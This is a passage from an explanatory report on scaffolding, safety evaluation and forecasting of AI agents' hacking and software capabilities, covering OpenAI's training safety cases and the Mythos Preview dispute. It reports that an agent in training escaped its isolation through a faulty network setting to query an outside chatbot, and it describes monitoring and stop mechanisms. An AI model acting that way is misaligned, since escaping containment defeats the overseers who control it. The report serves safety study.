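|---|---|---|
| Outsiders build a better scaffold | Retest the model in it | No new test if the product stays the same |
| The developer replaces the model | Retest | Retest, including the validator's coverage |
| The developer removes a validator | No new test, if the original tests assumed no safeguards | Retest |
| The agent gets a new tool | Retest with the tool | Retest the actions it makes possible |
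| New kinds of customer arrive | Retest only if they include more capable attackers | Retest on their requests |

Replacing the model is the easiest change to underestimate. A better model makes fewer errors, but the old validator may catch a smaller share of them, as Iyengar's figures for HumanEval showed. A developer who measures only the overall success rate might see an improvement and miss an increase in the most serious mistakes.

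It would save work to test a model's safety once without a scaffold and apply the result to every agent built on it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras examined whether this is reasonable. He tested six models on social bias, common misconceptions, requests they should or shouldn't refuse, and matters of opinion where a model might flatter the user. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers.

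A ReAct loop and a scaffold with a critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, which is within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. The third scaffold, map-reduce, has the model divide a question into parts, answer each part separately and then combine the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The parts usually left out the multiple-choice options, so the model worked on them as open-ended questions.

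Changing only the question format, between multiple-choice and open-ended, moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on three of the safety benchmarks and a general knowledge test, partly because Gringras had to score the two formats by different methods. To hold the format constant, Gringras tested another scaffold that gave the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without this scaffold. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it.

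Scaffolds shifted the scores very little when the format stayed the same. Gringras warns that this scaffold can't stand in for map-reduce, because every copy saw the full question. The ReAct loop's small effect is also less reassuring than it looks, because the loop queried the model again only after a tool call, and just 3,517 of 14,441 runs contained one. In the other three-quarters, the scaffold was little more than a single query with extra instructions. The study is good evidence that light scaffolding doesn't change a model's answers much on average, but it didn't test agents that move money or edit files.

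The averages also hide large differences between models. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers have to test safety in each configuration, which fits the view that a model and its scaffold should be scored only as a pair.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to training as well as release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new levels of capability bring new and complex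 behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the four layers of safeguards the company relies on, which such a case would draw on: the model's own training to behave as intended, limits on what it can reach, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, both the model and its safeguards must pass review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

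This is mostly a reliability argument, and its emphasis changes with the stage. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm, so it depends on isolation and monitoring. Controls are strict at this stage partly because researchers sometimes use much larger setups than customers do, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Tests of a single agent would be weak evidence about what 10,000 can do together.

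On 20 September, an agent in training escaped its isolation by using a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers. The incident is evidence that monitoring can catch escapes that isolation fails to prevent, but it can't show how often, because an escape that the monitors missed wouldn't appear in the record. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives OpenAI good reason to test whether the new layers fail independently, even if different people designed them.

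Two of OpenAI's measures directly address the problem of changing scaffolds. 日本時事新聞 explains that a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system works in the software that serves the model, so researchers' own programs don't need a stop function. Before staff use a new model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI also recreates recorded work from Codex, its coding agent, to see how the model tends to behave. Because these tests use realistic tasks, they are better evidence of reliability than questions put to the model alone, but only for the kinds of work in the records.

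## Whether base model scores can forecast dangerous capability

A safety case covers an existing system, but governments and developers also have to prepare for models that nobody has trained yet, because repairing vulnerable software and building safeguards take months. If an agent completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks today, they want to know when a later agent will complete 50%.

Nobody can test future models, so forecasters extrapolate from current ones. They combine base model scores into one measure of general ability, then estimate how an agent's performance rises with that ability. Finally, they extend the ability trend into the future to find the date on which the agent's score should pass the threshold. The scaffold makes it harder to estimate an agent's performance from its model's ability, because the same model can score very differently in two scaffolds.

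### A forecast made in February 2025

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of this chain. One measure of general ability was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models.

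Among the models that led the field at each date, ability rose roughly in a straight line:

ability = a × date + b

An S-shaped curve then converts ability into a benchmark score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × ability + d))

Pimpale and colleagues estimated a, b, c and d from past models. Together, the two formulas imply that the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by the same amount every year.

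To test the method, the researchers predicted the scores of later models from those of earlier ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical error for leading models was 8.2 percentage points with PC-1 and 9.5 with Elo, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. They chose Elo for the real forecasts because almost every leading model had a rating. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, though. The benchmarks also consisted of questions and instructions that didn't require an agent, so the test couldn't reveal errors caused by a change of scaffold.

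Those errors can be much larger. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and a 50-message limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified there, but 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it. That 29-point gap is three times the typical error of the Elo method. For each of two benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a low-elicitation forecast using only results from their simple scaffold, and a high-elicitation forecast that added the best public results.

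| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | 90% reached, low | 90% reached, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

### How the forecasts turned out

The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much too low. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, according to figures that Guo and colleagues collected. It passed the January 2026 forecast eight months early, though the use of a different simple scaffold may explain part of the difference. The high forecast seems to have been closer. Gringras and Salahshoor, writing in 2026, used 80.8% as the score of a well-equipped agent, about six points below the forecast.

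The forecasts also implied that the best scaffolds would lead simple ones by 33 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only about eight points from its developer's scaffold, which fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best scaffolds' lead was narrowing on software tasks. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curve to older models in a simple scaffold, so it couldn't account for newer models needing less help from scaffolding. They did warn that models trained to reason at length might progress faster than their data suggested.

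Even the high forecast underestimated progress on Cybench. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and wrote in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model "essentially saturates" the benchmark. If that means a score of at least 90%, an agent reached that score about eight months before the central forecast, at the start of the 95% interval.

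The two Cybench forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, probably because few people had worked on scaffolds for the benchmark, as Pimpale and colleagues suggest. A high-elicitation forecast covers only published methods, so it leaves out any scaffold that an attacker keeps secret.

The forecast date for agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was around December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to help much with planning.

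### A scaffold as extra training

An older approach converts the benefit of a scaffold into training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement as the factor by which developers would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

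1. Measure the performance of a model trained with computation C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure its performance again.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that would give a model the higher performance without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On some tests of facts and arithmetic, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. They estimated that LATS, an agent scaffold, gave a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval's programming problems compared with showing the model a few solved examples. Attempting each problem with the scaffold cost about 80 times as much.

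If a scaffold raises a model's score as much as ten times more training computation would, its gain equals about 30 months of growth in large training runs. This assumes that their computation doubles every nine months, a rate that Pimpale and colleagues cite. Better training methods would shorten this period. But the estimate would apply only to HumanEval, while more training usually improves a model at many things. Some scaffolds also provide things that training can't, such as access to current facts.

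Davidson and colleagues drew on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They didn't know how the gains would change with larger models or add up when developers combined enhancements. To allow for later enhancements, they suggested a safety buffer, much like the conservative threshold that Goemans and colleagues proposed a year later.

More recently, Gundlach and colleagues found hundredfold savings in the price of running agents in extreme cases. Because these savings are in price, they can't be compared directly with a compute-equivalent gain of 100. Gundlach and colleagues lacked the data to estimate how fast scaffolds have improved, so forecasters have a trend line for models but no comparable one for scaffolds.

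### From log-odds to a date

Log-odds offer a more direct way to turn a scaffold's benefit into months. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of tasks, and models gain 1.4 log-odds a year in the same scaffold. The starting point is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and a 50% success rate corresponds to zero, so models should reach 50% in about a year. Now suppose a better scaffold adds 0.7:

| Time from now | Original scaffold | Better scaffold |
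|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 33% |
| 6 months | 33% | 50% |
| 12 months | 50% | 67% |
| 18 months | 67% | 80% |

The better scaffold brings every level forward by six months:

time gained = scaffold's gain / models' yearly gain = 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.5 years

If models improved twice as fast, the same scaffold would equal only three months of model progress. The calculation also assumes that the scaffold adds 0.7 log-odds to every model, which is doubtful because a scaffold's effect depends on the model it is paired with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 33% to 62.2% was a gain of 1.2 log-odds, while Claude Sonnet 4's rise from 64.9% to 72.7% was a gain of less than 0.4. A forecaster who assumed the earlier gain would persist would have greatly overestimated the later one.

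A larger token budget can also shift the date. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That would be a gain of 2.1 log-odds, or a year and a half of progress at the rate in the table. Such runs are also cheap for an attacker, since they cost about $10 on average in AISI's tests with the 50-million-token limit.

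### Why a correct ranking isn't enough

Base scores might still show which model is most capable, even if they can't predict its exact score in a new scaffold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* offers some support for this. It predicted agents' full benchmark scores from their results on a subset of tasks, using data from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds. With the best selection method for each benchmark, leaving out one agent at a time gave a rank correlation of 0.95, and the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores. Leaving out a whole scaffold lowered the rank correlation only to 0.92 but reduced the variation explained to 65%.

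However, the study could use each new agent's results on some of the tasks, which forecasters don't have. Predicting how models will rank in a scaffold that nobody has run is harder. In the small τ-bench trial from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and finished last of three models in another.

Even a perfect ranking can't show whether a model has become dangerous. Suppose three models complete 30%, 35% and 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the danger threshold is 50%. A better scaffold raises their scores to 55%, 60% and 65%. Their order is the same, but all three are now over the threshold. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* advises against using its method for claims about absolute capability. A ranking is still useful for deciding which model to test first.

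### The trend in hacking ability

Hacking is a good test of these forecasts because AISI has tracked it for several years. To compare models over time, AISI gives each one 2.5 million tokens per task in a simple scaffold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

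In November 2025, AISI estimated that this 80% time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. With the revised estimate, the forecast time for the horizon to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours falls from about 39 months to 23.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Within the same token limit, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. It appeared about half a year after Sonnet 4.5. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, but progress was clearly much faster than either trend.

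The February estimate had looked stable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. That check only tests whether a single model drives the past trend, so it can't be used to predict whether the next model will follow it. AISI doesn't yet know whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI held the scaffold and token limit fixed, so neither can explain the jump. But AISI acknowledges that both make the models look less capable than they are. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

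### How soon open models catch up

Another way to forecast is to measure how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. If a closed model becomes dangerous, defenders can use this lag to estimate how long they have before people can run a similar model without safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI made no special effort to find a better scaffold for the open models, so the actual lag may be slightly shorter.

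In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. This doesn't necessarily mean the gap had widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests and models. AISI had also warned that its result couldn't show whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview's jump.

How far open models lag in general ability is an uncertain guide to how far they lag in hacking. Epoch AI found in May that they were about four months behind on its general index, a shorter lag than its later estimate for hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than overall. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

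A lag also doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing model is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. In the log-odds example, a scaffold that added 0.7 brought progress forward by six months, about as long as the lag. If a scaffold that good existed for hacking, an open model using it could match the best closed model in an ordinary scaffold.

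### The dispute over Mythos Preview

People argued over this possibility after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. The company said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their programs. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, replied that much of this ability was already widely available.

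In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, gave eight smaller or cheaper models code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out the subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Fort concluded that "the moat is the system, not the model", which is close to Zambelli's view of small models and scaffolds.

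The main objection is that Fort had already done the search. As a commenter points out in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, picking out a flaw in a few lines of code is much easier than finding it among a million. Fort acknowledges this, and that the prompts often contained hints and the models had no tools. He argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way, but these tests didn't include one.

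False alarms are another problem. Fort gave six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 attempts. Even if a model flagged only 10% of safe code, a scaffold that sent it 10,000 safe pieces would leave staff with 1,000 false reports to check, unless the scaffold could test them automatically. Fort agrees that a working system needs such checks.

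AISLE's complete system is stronger evidence that scaffolding matters. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that the system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning the code with Mythos Preview. But AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so this doesn't show that a small open model would have been enough.

Epoch AI's June review reached different conclusions about the two skills. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Fort also accepts that building attacks may depend more on having a leading model.

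The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so some of the increase may come from more searching. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

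A forecaster relying on base model scores could therefore underestimate how well a small model can find flaws when a scaffold handles the search and checks the results. The same forecaster would also have missed how far Mythos Preview moved ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, an advance that can be explained without a change of scaffold.

### When to trust the forecast

Base scores are most useful for forecasting a few months ahead, on familiar tasks and with scaffolds that add a similar amount to each model's score. Programming with strong models often meets these conditions, and Bulut's predictions for untested pairs missed by only four to seven points on average. An error that size can move the forecast date by months if the score is close to the threshold, but it matters little if the score is far away.

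Base model scores are much less reliable for forecasting dangerous capability when an attacker has a larger budget than the tester, when a new tool makes different actions possible, or when models already score near the benchmark's maximum. Starace warns that forecasts based on a single scaffold include that scaffold's effect without showing it. Hacking combines several of these problems, so a forecast needs separate estimates of how fast models are improving and how much today's score would rise with better elicitation.

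Testers can get the first estimate by running every new model in the same scaffold with the same budget. To get the second, they need to run the latest model with the best scaffold and largest budget that a plausible attacker could use. They should repeat both tests when a developer updates a model, because AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

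The second estimate can greatly change the forecast. In the log-odds example, with the original scaffold, a model that scores 20% would take a year to reach the 50% threshold. If better elicitation added 2.1 log-odds, as in AISI's illustration of a larger token budget, the same model would already score 67%.
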